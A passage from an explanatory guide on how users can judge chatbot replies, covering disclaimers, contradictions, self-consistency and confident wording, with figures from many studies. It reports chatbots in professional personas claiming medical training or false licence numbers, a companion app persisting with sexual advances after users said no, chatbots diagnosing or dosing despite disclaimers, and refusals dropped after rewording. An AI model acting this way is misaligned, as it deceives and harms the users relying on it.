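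Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, examined 35,055 replies about mental health from 41 models. When the question appeared to come from a patient or a relative, 95% of replies recommended a professional, but only 14% included a disclaimer about the model's qualifications. When the same case appeared to come from a clinician, 66% recommended a professional and 6% included the disclaimer.

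Models varied widely around these averages. Across all questions, 21 of the 41 models gave the disclaimer in fewer than 2% of replies, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave it in 91%. The rate also depends on how the questions are worded and how disclaimers are counted. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of its mental-health replies in Sharma and colleagues' test, but in only 12% of its replies to patients in the later test. A user who sees no disclaimer therefore can't conclude that the chatbot is more competent or that the question is less risky.

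A disclaimer also does not reliably mark a dangerous answer. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tests the two models on ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share of potentially harmful answers. Ten cases are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

### Remembering a disclaimer that was never there

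People find it harder to notice that a disclaimer is missing than to notice one that is present. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that tried to change their views on a policy. One group saw a label saying the content was AI-generated, first on a card and then in a banner throughout the chat, and 97.8% of them remembered it. But 29.5% of the people who saw no label mistakenly remembered one. Since August 2026, the European Union has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, so people may increasingly assume that they have seen such a notice.

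A sentence at the end of a long reply is easier to miss than that label, which was deliberately prominent. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), an eye-tracking study of people reading news articles, 6 of 40 readers said they had not noticed or read the AI disclosure in at least one session.

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much a disclaimer had influenced them. The average rating was 3.12 without a disclaimer and between 3.23 and 3.40 with one. The survey was small, and the question was worded as if a disclaimer existed, which may have led people to give a middling answer. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it had increased their confidence in the information.

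People who read a disclaimer may not act on it. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people about 15 medical replies and found no consistent link between disclaimers and the intention to seek a second opinion. The disclaimers differed in wording, and the replies in accuracy and tone, so the study can't isolate the effect of the disclaimer.

### When advice after a disclaimer is a breach

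When a user writes that she has felt low and tired for four months, a chatbot may begin its reply with "I can't diagnose you" and then go on to diagnose her.

| What the reply adds | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| "Months of low mood and tiredness are common signs of depression." | No. It describes the condition without deciding whether she has it. |
| "This could be depression or a thyroid problem. A doctor can test your thyroid." | No. It applies general knowledge to her case but leaves the diagnosis open. |
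| "If you think about ending your life, call a crisis line now." | No. It tells her what to do, but it is safety advice and does not diagnose anything. |
| "You have moderate depression, and nothing is physically wrong." | Yes. It makes the diagnosis it said it could not make. |
| "Start taking sertraline tomorrow." | In substance, yes. It names no illness, but choosing an antidepressant for her presupposes a diagnosis. |

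Whether a reply contradicts a disclaimer depends on the disclaimer's wording. A chatbot that says "I'm not a doctor" can give any advice without contradicting itself, just as a neighbour who isn't one can recommend a medicine. But if it says "This is general information, not medical advice", an instruction meant for one particular reader contradicts the disclaimer because it is no longer general.

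The same reasoning applies to legal and therapeutic disclaimers. The tenant's chatbot could have stayed within its stated limit by explaining when landlords may keep a deposit, but telling her to withhold her own rent was advice on an individual case. A chatbot that says it is not a therapist can still teach a breathing exercise, but it contradicts itself if it later says that talking to it can replace the user's therapy sessions.

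Models often distinguish between information and personal instruction when they answer lay users. Flathers and colleagues found that models' replies about obsessive-compulsive disorder gave a dose with 80 of 211 mentions of two antipsychotic drugs when the question seemed to come from a clinician, but with only 4 of 82 when it seemed to come from a patient or relative. A typical reply to a lay question was that "sometimes doctors add a low-dose antipsychotic" if the first treatment only partly works. But the researchers wrote all the questions themselves, so anyone who writes like a clinician may get the doses as well.

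Courts may have to decide where such advice becomes medical practice. David Rosenthal alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that ChatGPT helped him select medications, gave him dosage instructions and reassured him when he went against his doctor (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, 2026). CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports another suit that accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence. These are allegations, and they raise a different question from whether a chatbot contradicted its own disclaimer, because a chatbot could give unlawful medical advice without ever stating a limit.

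### Chatbots that claim to be doctors

Some chatbots claim the qualifications that a disclaimer would deny. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested 16 models by asking how they had acquired their knowledge and what its limits were. With neutral instructions, they acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8% of replies. When the system prompt told them to act as a neurosurgeon, financial advisor, small-business owner or classical musician, the rate fell to 36.2%. Some models in the neurosurgeon role described going through medical school and surgical training. Diep did not ask the models directly whether they were AIs, and a reply that didn't mention it was not necessarily a lie.

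Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon instructions raised the rate of honest answers from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. Users normally can't see these instructions, so they can't tell from one honest answer how the same model will describe itself in another product.

Anyone who knows they are talking to a program can immediately reject its story about surgical training. Most people probably do know, at least in an ordinary chat. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98% to 99% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, said they had talked to an AI. A chatbot's claim to hold a licence may still mislead someone who assumes that a medical authority has approved the program.

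In May 2026 Pennsylvania asked a court to stop the company behind Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters, from practising medicine unlawfully. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) alleges that the company violated the state's Medical Practice Act. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, describes a reporter's similar conversations with characters on five other sites, including Replika and Nomi.AI. All the characters claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a false licence number when prompted. Unlike a general air of expertise, a licence number can be checked against a register outside the conversation. The name must match too, because an invented number could belong to a real doctor.

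### When a companion chatbot ignores "no"

Users are best placed to notice when a chatbot crosses limits they set themselves. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) studied 154,315 reviews of Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner, from September 2017 to October 2023. They used automatic filters and human checks to find 800 complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. In 177 of these complaints (22.1%), users described persistent behaviour, which often continued after they had said "no" or "stop" or mentioned a partner.

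Another 10.6% of the complaints described the app failing to enforce limits that users had set with its own controls. Some users voted down the chatbot's messages and saw no change. Others chose a relationship such as "friend" or "brother", and the chatbot still made advances.

Limited input can make a chatbot lose a request from early in a conversation, but it can't explain a sexual advance that comes right after a refusal. Namvarpour and colleagues link some rises in complaints to product changes, such as a feature that let the chatbot send erotic selfies. The company restricted sexual features after critical press coverage and an order from Italy's data protection agency to stop using Italian users' data, and complaints then fell.

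The 800 reviews come only from people who noticed something, objected to it and wrote about it, so these figures do not measure how common such breaches were or how often users noticed them. Harassment complaints never exceeded 3% of a month's reviews. The app also used older models than today's companions do. Regulators have continued to act against companion chatbots over other harms. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes one example, a lawsuit in Kentucky.

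### What a breach is evidence of

When a chatbot crosses a limit it has stated, the limit has failed to predict its behaviour, but the reply may still be accurate. For example, a chatbot may write an accurate essay that it was not supposed to write. In Liu and colleagues' data, 149 conversations contained a forbidden action and 91 contained incorrect content. Even if all 91 were among the 149, the other 58 (39%) would have contained nothing that the researchers' method labelled incorrect. By the same reasoning, at least 81% of the conversations with a skipped step had no content labelled incorrect.

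When a chatbot refuses and later answers, the user should look at what changed in between. If a pharmacist explains that she is checking a prescription, that context may make a more detailed answer appropriate. The refusal may also have been a mistake. Liu and colleagues label needless refusals separately, and their example is a teaching chatbot that is allowed to explain concepts but refuses to say what a p-value is. If the student objects and the chatbot then explains the term, it has corrected an error.

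Chatbots sometimes answer a question they had refused, even though the user has changed nothing that matters. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* finds that refusals to recommend a remedy depended more on the date and the chatbot than on the complaint, and that the researchers often got around them. A user who gets an answer by repeating or rewording a question learns that the refusal was not firm, but still has to judge the answer on other grounds.

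A breach matters most to users who were relying on the limit for protection. If a companion chatbot mentions a dead relative after a user asked it not to, she can tell that her request did not work without checking whether the remark is true, and repeating the request may not help.

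## Contradictions within and between replies

Users can catch a contradiction, like many crossed limits, by comparing the chatbot's own statements. How hard this is depends on whether the statements are a line apart or in different conversations.

| Where the two statements are | Example | What the user needs in order to compare them |
|---|---|---|
| In one reply | The tenant's chatbot gives a deadline of 30 days and later one of 14 | To read the whole reply closely |
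| In distant turns | The chatbot lists registration as a step in setting up an e-reader, then later agrees that only choosing a book is left | To remember the earlier turn or scroll back |
| In answers to a repeated question | The country with the highest life expectancy is Japan in one conversation and Hong Kong in another | To have asked twice and kept both answers |
| Before and after a challenge | The chatbot gives one date, the user writes "Are you sure?", and it gives another | Nothing more, since both answers are on the screen |

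The e-reader example comes from *MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of how chatbots handle conversations with several turns. The chatbot had told the user to register the device after connecting it to Wi-Fi. The user later said it was connected and asked whether the only step left was to choose a book, and most leading models of the time agreed. Conversations in the test average five turns and about 1,230 words, so the earlier step was probably still in the models' input. A user who asks this question has probably forgotten about registration, so she is unlikely to notice that the chatbot left it out.

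The two answers about life expectancy come from *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024). Someone who asks only once has no second answer to compare with the first. If a chatbot reverses its answer after a challenge, the change is easy to see but hard to interpret, because chatbots sometimes abandon correct answers when users push back.

### Differences that are not contradictions

Two replies can differ without contradicting each other. Before their main experiment, Lee, Son and colleagues asked ChatGPT 20 questions. They then repeated or reworded the questions, or asked ChatGPT to confirm its answers, and compared 60 pairs of replies. They found five kinds of difference: a different main answer, a different number of supporting details, different details, fuller details, and the same content in other words. The last kind was the most common. Only a different main answer is necessarily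 a contradiction, although different details may also conflict.

Kim, Wu and colleagues, who found the two accounts of HTTPS by asking security questions ten times each, also found replies that differed in detail. In two runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the same default file permissions for a Linux computer, but only one reply advised stricter settings for private data. Both replies can be correct, but a user who saw only the less detailed one might have left private files less protected than she wanted.

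The tenant's chatbot might first write, "The deadline for returning your deposit is 30 days." A later statement may or may not contradict this, depending on what else the chatbot writes.

| Later statement | Is it a contradiction? |
|---|---|
| "Your landlord has 30 days to pay the deposit back." | No. Only the wording has changed. |
| "Since you have now told me that your landlord is deducting nothing, the deadline is 14 days." | No, if the law treats the two cases differently. The context has changed, although the first answer was incomplete. |
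| "The city shortened the deadline to 14 days last week." | No, if the first answer was written before the change. The information is new. |
| "I wrote 30 days earlier, but that was wrong. The deadline is 14 days." | The two figures conflict, but the chatbot has openly withdrawn the first. |
| "The deadline is 14 days." | Yes, if nothing else has changed. |

*RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations with deliberate flaws, similarly distinguishes open correction from silent change. Its instructions for a sound reply allow the chatbot to change its position if it acknowledges what changed and why. After an open correction, the user knows which statement to discard but still has to check the replacement.

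When two of a chatbot's statements seem to conflict, a user can look in its replies for an explanation that reconciles them. For example, if the chatbot gave two deadlines for returning a deposit and wrote that the shorter one applies when the landlord deducts nothing, she can check that condition. If the chatbot gave no such explanation, she may be inventing one herself.

### Why readers miss contradictions

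To notice a contradiction, a reader must have both statements in mind, recognise that they are about the same thing, and infer that they cannot both be true. Psychologists studied how people fail at this long before chatbots existed.

*Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* describes an experiment in which many readers did not notice contradictory statements in short paragraphs. When they later recalled the text, those who had missed the contradiction often remembered only one of the statements or neither. Others explained the contradiction away. The paper suggests that these readers trusted their overall interpretation of the text or their existing beliefs too much. A tenant who has settled on 30 days may similarly read a chatbot's "14 days" as a special case, even though the chatbot never mentioned one.

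Good memory and sound logic do not guarantee that people will notice a contradiction either. *Realizing That You Don't Understand* reports studies of schoolchildren in which even 12-year-olds accepted many essays with seemingly obvious inconsistencies. They could remember the relevant information and could draw the inference, but they often failed to combine the two. Children noticed explicit contradictions more often than ones they had to infer.

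Adults also miss explicit contradictions, even when they are looking for them. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, asked 94 psychology students to search short texts for contradictions. Each student read three texts, one that was sound and two that ended with neighbouring sentences that contradicted each other. Half read single paragraphs, and the other half read the same paragraphs after two introductory ones. All the students could reread the whole text at any time.

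The researchers also varied how the last sentence introduced the contradictory claim. One text mentioned "the erratic changes" in public opinion. In one version, the next sentence called these changes "this stability", as if the reader already knew about it. In another, the sentence presented the claim as a new conclusion, ending with "thus stabilizing political opinions".

After each text, the students rated their understanding from 1 to 4. Glenberg and his colleagues counted an "illusion of knowing" when a student missed the contradiction but gave a rating of 3 or 4. The last column of the table shows d', the measure of sensitivity introduced earlier, calculated from the paper's counts of contradictions found and of false alarms about the last two sentences of the texts without contradictions.

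| Text | How the last sentence presents the claim | Missed the contradiction | Missed it and felt they understood | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | As already known | 5 of 47 (11%) | 6% | 2.3 |
| One paragraph | As new | 15 of 47 (32%) | 15% | 1.5 |
| Three paragraphs | As already known | 17 of 47 (36%) | 23% | 1.2 |
| Three paragraphs | As new | 29 of 47 (62%) | 51% | 0.6 |

The students who read longer texts were no more reluctant to flag a problem. Students wrongly flagged those two sentences in 19% of the longer sound texts, compared with 15% of the shorter ones. The longer texts therefore made it harder to tell contradictory sentences from sound ones.

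Glenberg and his colleagues attribute the results to how readers connect sentences. When a sentence refers to something as already known, readers look for the earlier idea and are likely to discover a mismatch. When a sentence presents something as new, they have no reason to look for a match, so they add it to what they have read. Introductory paragraphs give readers more places to attach a new idea, so they are less likely to attach it to the one sentence it contradicts.

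This account explains why readers miss contradictions, but not why they then feel confident. The researchers propose that people assume they understand a text until something signals a problem, such as an unfamiliar technical term. This saves effort and usually works, but readers who miss a contradiction get no such signal. In a preliminary study with a 1,600-word text, the last key passage contradicted something readers could infer from earlier passages. Nobody noticed, and 95% were confident they had understood the passage.

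A chatbot's reply often resembles the hardest version of this task because it runs to several paragraphs and words its conclusion differently from the earlier text. A tenant who reads "That 14-day deadline" would look back for an earlier mention, but one who reads "Landlords therefore have 14 days" might not. Chatbot users are also rarely told to look for contradictions. But the students were only preparing for a short test, and a tenant with money at stake may read more carefully.

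### When an explanation contradicts its own answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied how people react to contradictions in chatbots' replies. They first watched 16 people, half of whom had technical knowledge of language models, think aloud as they used ChatGPT in June 2024. Each participant tried to answer three questions, including general ones such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo.

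ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 attempts, and participants rejected only one of these answers. It was wrong in 13 attempts, and in nine of these the participant's final answer matched it. In the remaining attempt it gave no answer. Some participants noticed contradictions. In one reply, ChatGPT stated that Paris had hosted the Games more often, but also that Paris and the other city had each hosted them twice. In another conversation, it gave 2008 as the date of Tesla's first car and later gave 2006. The participant, who had good technical knowledge, noticed the change, checked individual facts over three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer.

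The researchers then asked participants to repeat the tasks using follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong. Participants changed their answer in only 3 of 47 attempts, each time from wrong to right. Their confidence rose in 19 attempts and fell in 8. Their reasons for feeling more confident included seeing ChatGPT repeat its answer, while some felt less confident when it changed its answer.

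Checking sources seemed to help more. Across both rounds, participants gave a right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT 11 times, and they had checked sources in seven of these cases. But in four of the 30 attempts where participants checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

For the main experiment, the team recruited 308 American adults online. Each answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, using prepared replies from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were right, half came with an explanation, and half came with links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations (a 2 × 2 × 2 design), and the researchers randomly assigned the combinations to questions. They had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study answered correctly.

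| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Would ask a follow-up about a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They also made people feel more confident and less inclined to ask further questions. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Participants agreed with Theta's right answers more often than its wrong ones only when it provided sources. Even with sources, they accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

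Of the 308 participants, 189 did not open a single source link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because more careful readers were more likely to open links. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which users cannot always expect.

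Three of the 12 wrong answers had explanations that contradicted them. Asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered yes. It then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share just under half. Another answer was that skin has a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but its explanation gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third was that the platypus is the only mammal that does not give birth to live young, but its explanation mentioned the echidna as an exception.

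| Explanation for a wrong answer | Replies shown | Agreed with Theta | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted itself | 155 | 69.7% | 30.3% |
| Was consistent | 461 | 83.3% | 16.7% |

Participants followed the wrong answer less often when its explanation contradicted it, but about seven in ten still followed it. Without any explanation, they agreed with wrong answers 73.2% of the time, averaged over replies with and without sources. So the contradictions did little more than cancel the extra persuasion an explanation usually brings.

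The researchers did not measure whether the participants who followed these answers had noticed the contradiction. They expected that most people could notice it, because the replies were under 180 words and needed no special knowledge. Nineteen participants wrote that they disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself. The team also analysed 200 of the follow-up questions that participants wanted to ask. In three of these, participants pointed out a contradiction within an explanation, and one of the three began "213 isn't two thirds of 430". Three is a small number, but only about 6% of all the replies in the experiment contained a contradiction. Some people may have missed the problem in the Brazil answer because seeing it required a calculation.

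Kim, Vaughan and colleagues used contradictory explanations that ChatGPT had happened to produce, so contradiction was not randomly assigned. Only three items had such explanations, and participants may have doubted those answers more for other reasons, such as finding them less plausible. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment cannot show how often a contradiction would lead people to reject a right answer.

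The three items also made the mistake unusually easy to correct once people noticed it. Each item had only two possible answers, and the details in the explanation pointed to the right one. A participant who trusted the population figures could answer the question about Brazil without looking anything up, but the tenant can't tell from her two deadlines which one is right.

### Seeing several answers to the same question

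*One vs. Many* tested how people respond to conflicting answers shown together. Lee, Son and colleagues gave 252 people one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages named the United Kingdom, the right answer, and others named Germany. The researchers edited the passages so that only the country differed. In a pilot study, only about a fifth of people knew or guessed the answer without help.

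When the passages disagreed, participants rated the AI as less capable but did better on questions about what they had read. Both effects were stronger with two passages than with three. The study is mainly of historical interest because the passages all answered the same question and came from the version of ChatGPT available in September 2023. It measured understanding rather than reliance. Participants also saw the conflicting answers together, so they did not have to remember one conversation while reading another.

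Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed 19 people at a university one answer from GPT-4 and then ten, or the reverse. In one condition, the interface highlighted similar parts of the ten answers. The researchers found no statistically significant effects on ratings of workload, trust or how human the system seemed, although 19 people are too few to rule out moderate effects.

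In interviews, some participants took agreement between the replies as evidence that the model was reliable. One said that the ten replies had "a lot of overlap, which makes me feel like it's pretty reliable." Another said that frequent disagreement would lower their trust, but was also reassured by the variety of facts across the replies, which they took as a sign that the system was "really knowledgeable".

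A majority of replies can mislead a user, as one of the questions shows. Keira is the oldest child in her family and has a brother, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, and Olive is the youngest in hers and has a sister. Which of them has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten replies in one display began by naming Keira. Five of those eight later said that Keira's brother must be younger than her, contradicting their own answer. Reading one of those five carefully would have helped the user more than counting the answers.

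### How often chatbots agree with themselves

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from business research was true or false, and compared the answers with the published findings. In 2025, GPT-5 mini was right all ten times for 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times for 13.9%, so it gave the same answer every time for 86.8%. The news site SciTechDaily reported that ChatGPT was consistent for only about 73% of questions, but that figure is the share it answered correctly all ten times.

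These figures give a rough estimate of how well agreement between answers indicates that they are correct. Overall, 20% of answers were wrong. When all ten answers agreed, 16% were wrong (13.9 divided by 86.8), compared with about 46% when they did not all agree. A user who sees the answers differ should therefore become much more doubtful, but seeing ten identical answers should make her only slightly more confident.

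Cicek and colleagues recommend asking the same question several times to detect unstable answers, which can reveal uncertainty in a chatbot's output. Repeating the question cannot expose a mistake that the chatbot makes every time. GPT-5 mini tended to call hypotheses true and identified only 16.4% of the unsupported ones.

Newer models are often more consistent, but this depends on the task. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) tested how consistently models answered two survey questions when they played the same respondent ten times. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98 on both questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other. These scores are not directly comparable with the 90% to 97% that Kim, Wu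 and colleagues found on security questions, because that test used a lenient threshold and allowed long answers in the model's own words.

On harder questions, agreement between a chatbot's repeated answers can be a poor guide to their accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, with 50 answers to each question in each run. Agreement had only a weak to moderate positive correlation with accuracy. The full GPT-4.1 model was the most consistent on the science questions. At least 80% of its answers agreed in 77% of cases, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. Students on a university course ran the tests and did not record the exact model versions, but a smaller test with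 recorded versions also found the larger model more consistent and no more accurate.

Agreement becomes less informative when a model's mistakes resemble one another. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured this with the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random are the same:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong replies to a question, and nₐ is the number of those that give the wrong answer a. Suppose the legal deadline is 21 days and the tenant asks her question eight times. The chatbot answers "21 days" three times, "30 days" four times and "14 days" once. Five replies are wrong, so C = (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6, and the most common answer, 30 days, is wrong. If the five wrong replies had all given different answers, C would have been 0 and the right answer would have been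 the most common.

Althoubi compared two sizes of the Qwen3 model, each against itself, with reasoning mode on and off. In this mode, the model writes out steps before it answers. In all ten comparisons across five sets of questions, wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the index rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so users are better off with it. But when a model does make a mistake in this mode, asking again is more likely to produce the same one.

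Larger models may have a similar problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in its default reply and in 15 further samples. In two families of older models, larger models made far fewer mistakes that varied between samples, but about as many or slightly more that were repeated in every sample. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared models and found that the more self-consistent ones were also more vulnerable to known medical mistakes, after accounting for their scores on tests of medical knowledge. Within a single model, however, the topics with the most consistent answers were not the ones with the most mistakes.

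Asking a second model may reveal some mistakes that repeating the question to the first cannot. Of the questions on which one model in Tan and colleagues' study made the same mistake every time, another model consistently made that mistake on only 9.6%. But Ding found that two of the three Claude models tested chose the same wrong answers as GPT more often than chance would predict. Agreement between different chatbots therefore doesn't prove that an answer is correct either.

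### How much a contradiction should change a user's mind

An example with invented numbers shows how much a user can learn from a contradiction within a single reply. Suppose that a chatbot's main answer is wrong in 20% of replies, and that contradictions appear in 25% of the wrong replies and in 2% of the right ones, where they affect only minor details. Out of 1,000 replies, the user would see the following.

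| | Contains a contradiction | Contains none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main answer wrong | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Main answer right | 16 | 784 | 800 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

If a reply contains a contradiction, the probability that its main answer is wrong rises from 20% to about 76% (50 of 66). If it contains none, the probability falls only to about 16% (150 of 934), so consistency is weak reassurance. A user who noticed every contradiction and relied on nothing else would miss three quarters of the wrong answers, because those replies contain no contradictions.

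A contradiction is less likely to indicate an error when errors are rare. If only 5% of the chatbot's main answers were wrong and the other rates stayed the same, a contradiction would raise the probability that an answer is wrong to only about 40%.

These calculations assume that the user notices every contradiction. Suppose she notices only half of them, whether the main answer is right or wrong. When she notices one, the probability that the main answer is wrong is still 76%, because she misses the same share of contradictions in both cases. When she notices none, the probability is about 18%, only slightly below the 20% she started with. If the answer matters, she should therefore check a reply that seems consistent almost as carefully as if she had not looked for contradictions.

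## How confident wording, fluency and tone affect error detection

A tenant who doesn't know housing law and finds no contradiction in a chatbot's reply can judge it by little more than how confident, long, well organised and friendly it is. When a person is answering, these signs often tell us something, because someone who knows nothing about rental deposits will usually hesitate or run out of things to say. But a language model can write fluent, detailed prose about deposits even when it gets the deadline wrong.

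Even people asked to assess replies can judge them by how they are written. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judged replies from several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. The scoring forms also changed between rounds, so the denser tasks may not be the only reason.

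A feature of a reply can strongly influence users without predicting errors. Its cue validity is how well it predicts whether the reply is wrong. Suppose a chatbot hedges in 30% of its right replies and 30% of its wrong ones, and words the rest confidently. A user flags 40% of the hedged replies and 10% of the confident ones. She will flag 19% of the wrong replies (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.10) and also 19% of the right ones, so her d' with this chatbot is zero.

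### The gap between a model's confidence and its users' confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025), measured how much of a model's uncertainty reaches its users. They measured the model's confidence using probabilities that ordinary chatbot users don't see. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

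In the first experiment, 122 American adults each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and its usual explanations. They estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers scored the users' and the models' confidence in two ways. The first score, expected calibration error, is the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy, as in the earlier calibration example. A gap of 10 points would count as 0.10, and lower scores are better.

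The second score, the area under the curve or AUC, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

AUC = pairs in which the right answer got more confidence / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

If a user rates three right answers 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones 85% and 50%, the right answer has the higher rating in four of the six right-wrong pairs, for an AUC of 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

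| Measure | Confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o (small version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | The model's own | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| | Users, with usual explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| | Users, with matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination | The model's own | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| | Users, with usual explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| | Users, with matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

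Users given the usual explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities distinguished them fairly well. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did not reliably do better.

On the multiple-choice questions, users' calibration errors came mainly from overconfidence, though the choice of questions may have exaggerated that overconfidence. To cover all levels of model confidence, the researchers included more hard questions than usual, and GPT-4o answered 63% of the selected trivia questions correctly, compared with 85% of the full sample. A participant who expected its normal performance would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions matters less for discrimination, which depends only on which answers users trusted more.

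In the second experiment, another 179 people saw answers that began with a version of "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Users were more confident when the wording was more certain. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but did not help them spot wrong answers. Across the three models, users' discrimination between right and wrong answers averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the opening statement, which was about nine words long.

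The "matched wording" rows in the table come from a simulation. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "not sure" when GPT-3.5's probability was 0.65 or lower. They chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which inflates the result. For GPT-3.5, discrimination averaged 0.649 across all the cut-offs they tried, which was still better than with the usual explanations.

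Being better able to tell correct answers from incorrect ones did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but not which of the other options was right.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound more confident than the model's probabilities warrant. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model that has already written an answer may also continue with text that fits it. If the tenant's chatbot has written "30 days", the most likely next sentences support 30 days, even if 14 was almost as probable beforehand.

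### Do explanations from newer models help?

The models in that study are now several generations old. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a related experiment with DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Each of 125 high-school graduates judged the model's answers to eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each one they correctly judged as right or wrong. Five groups of 25 saw different material alongside the answers. The last column below gives d', calculated from the acceptance rates, with a rejected wrong answer counted as a hit.

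| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.2 |
| The full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.6 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.4 |
| An explanation supporting the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.5 |

The paper concludes that only seeing arguments for and against an answer improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but its figures don't fully support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so they told right from wrong about as well as people who saw the arguments. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments and could easily be off by ten points, so the ranking of the groups is uncertain.

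The full reasoning still misled many participants. When they rated it as helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong.

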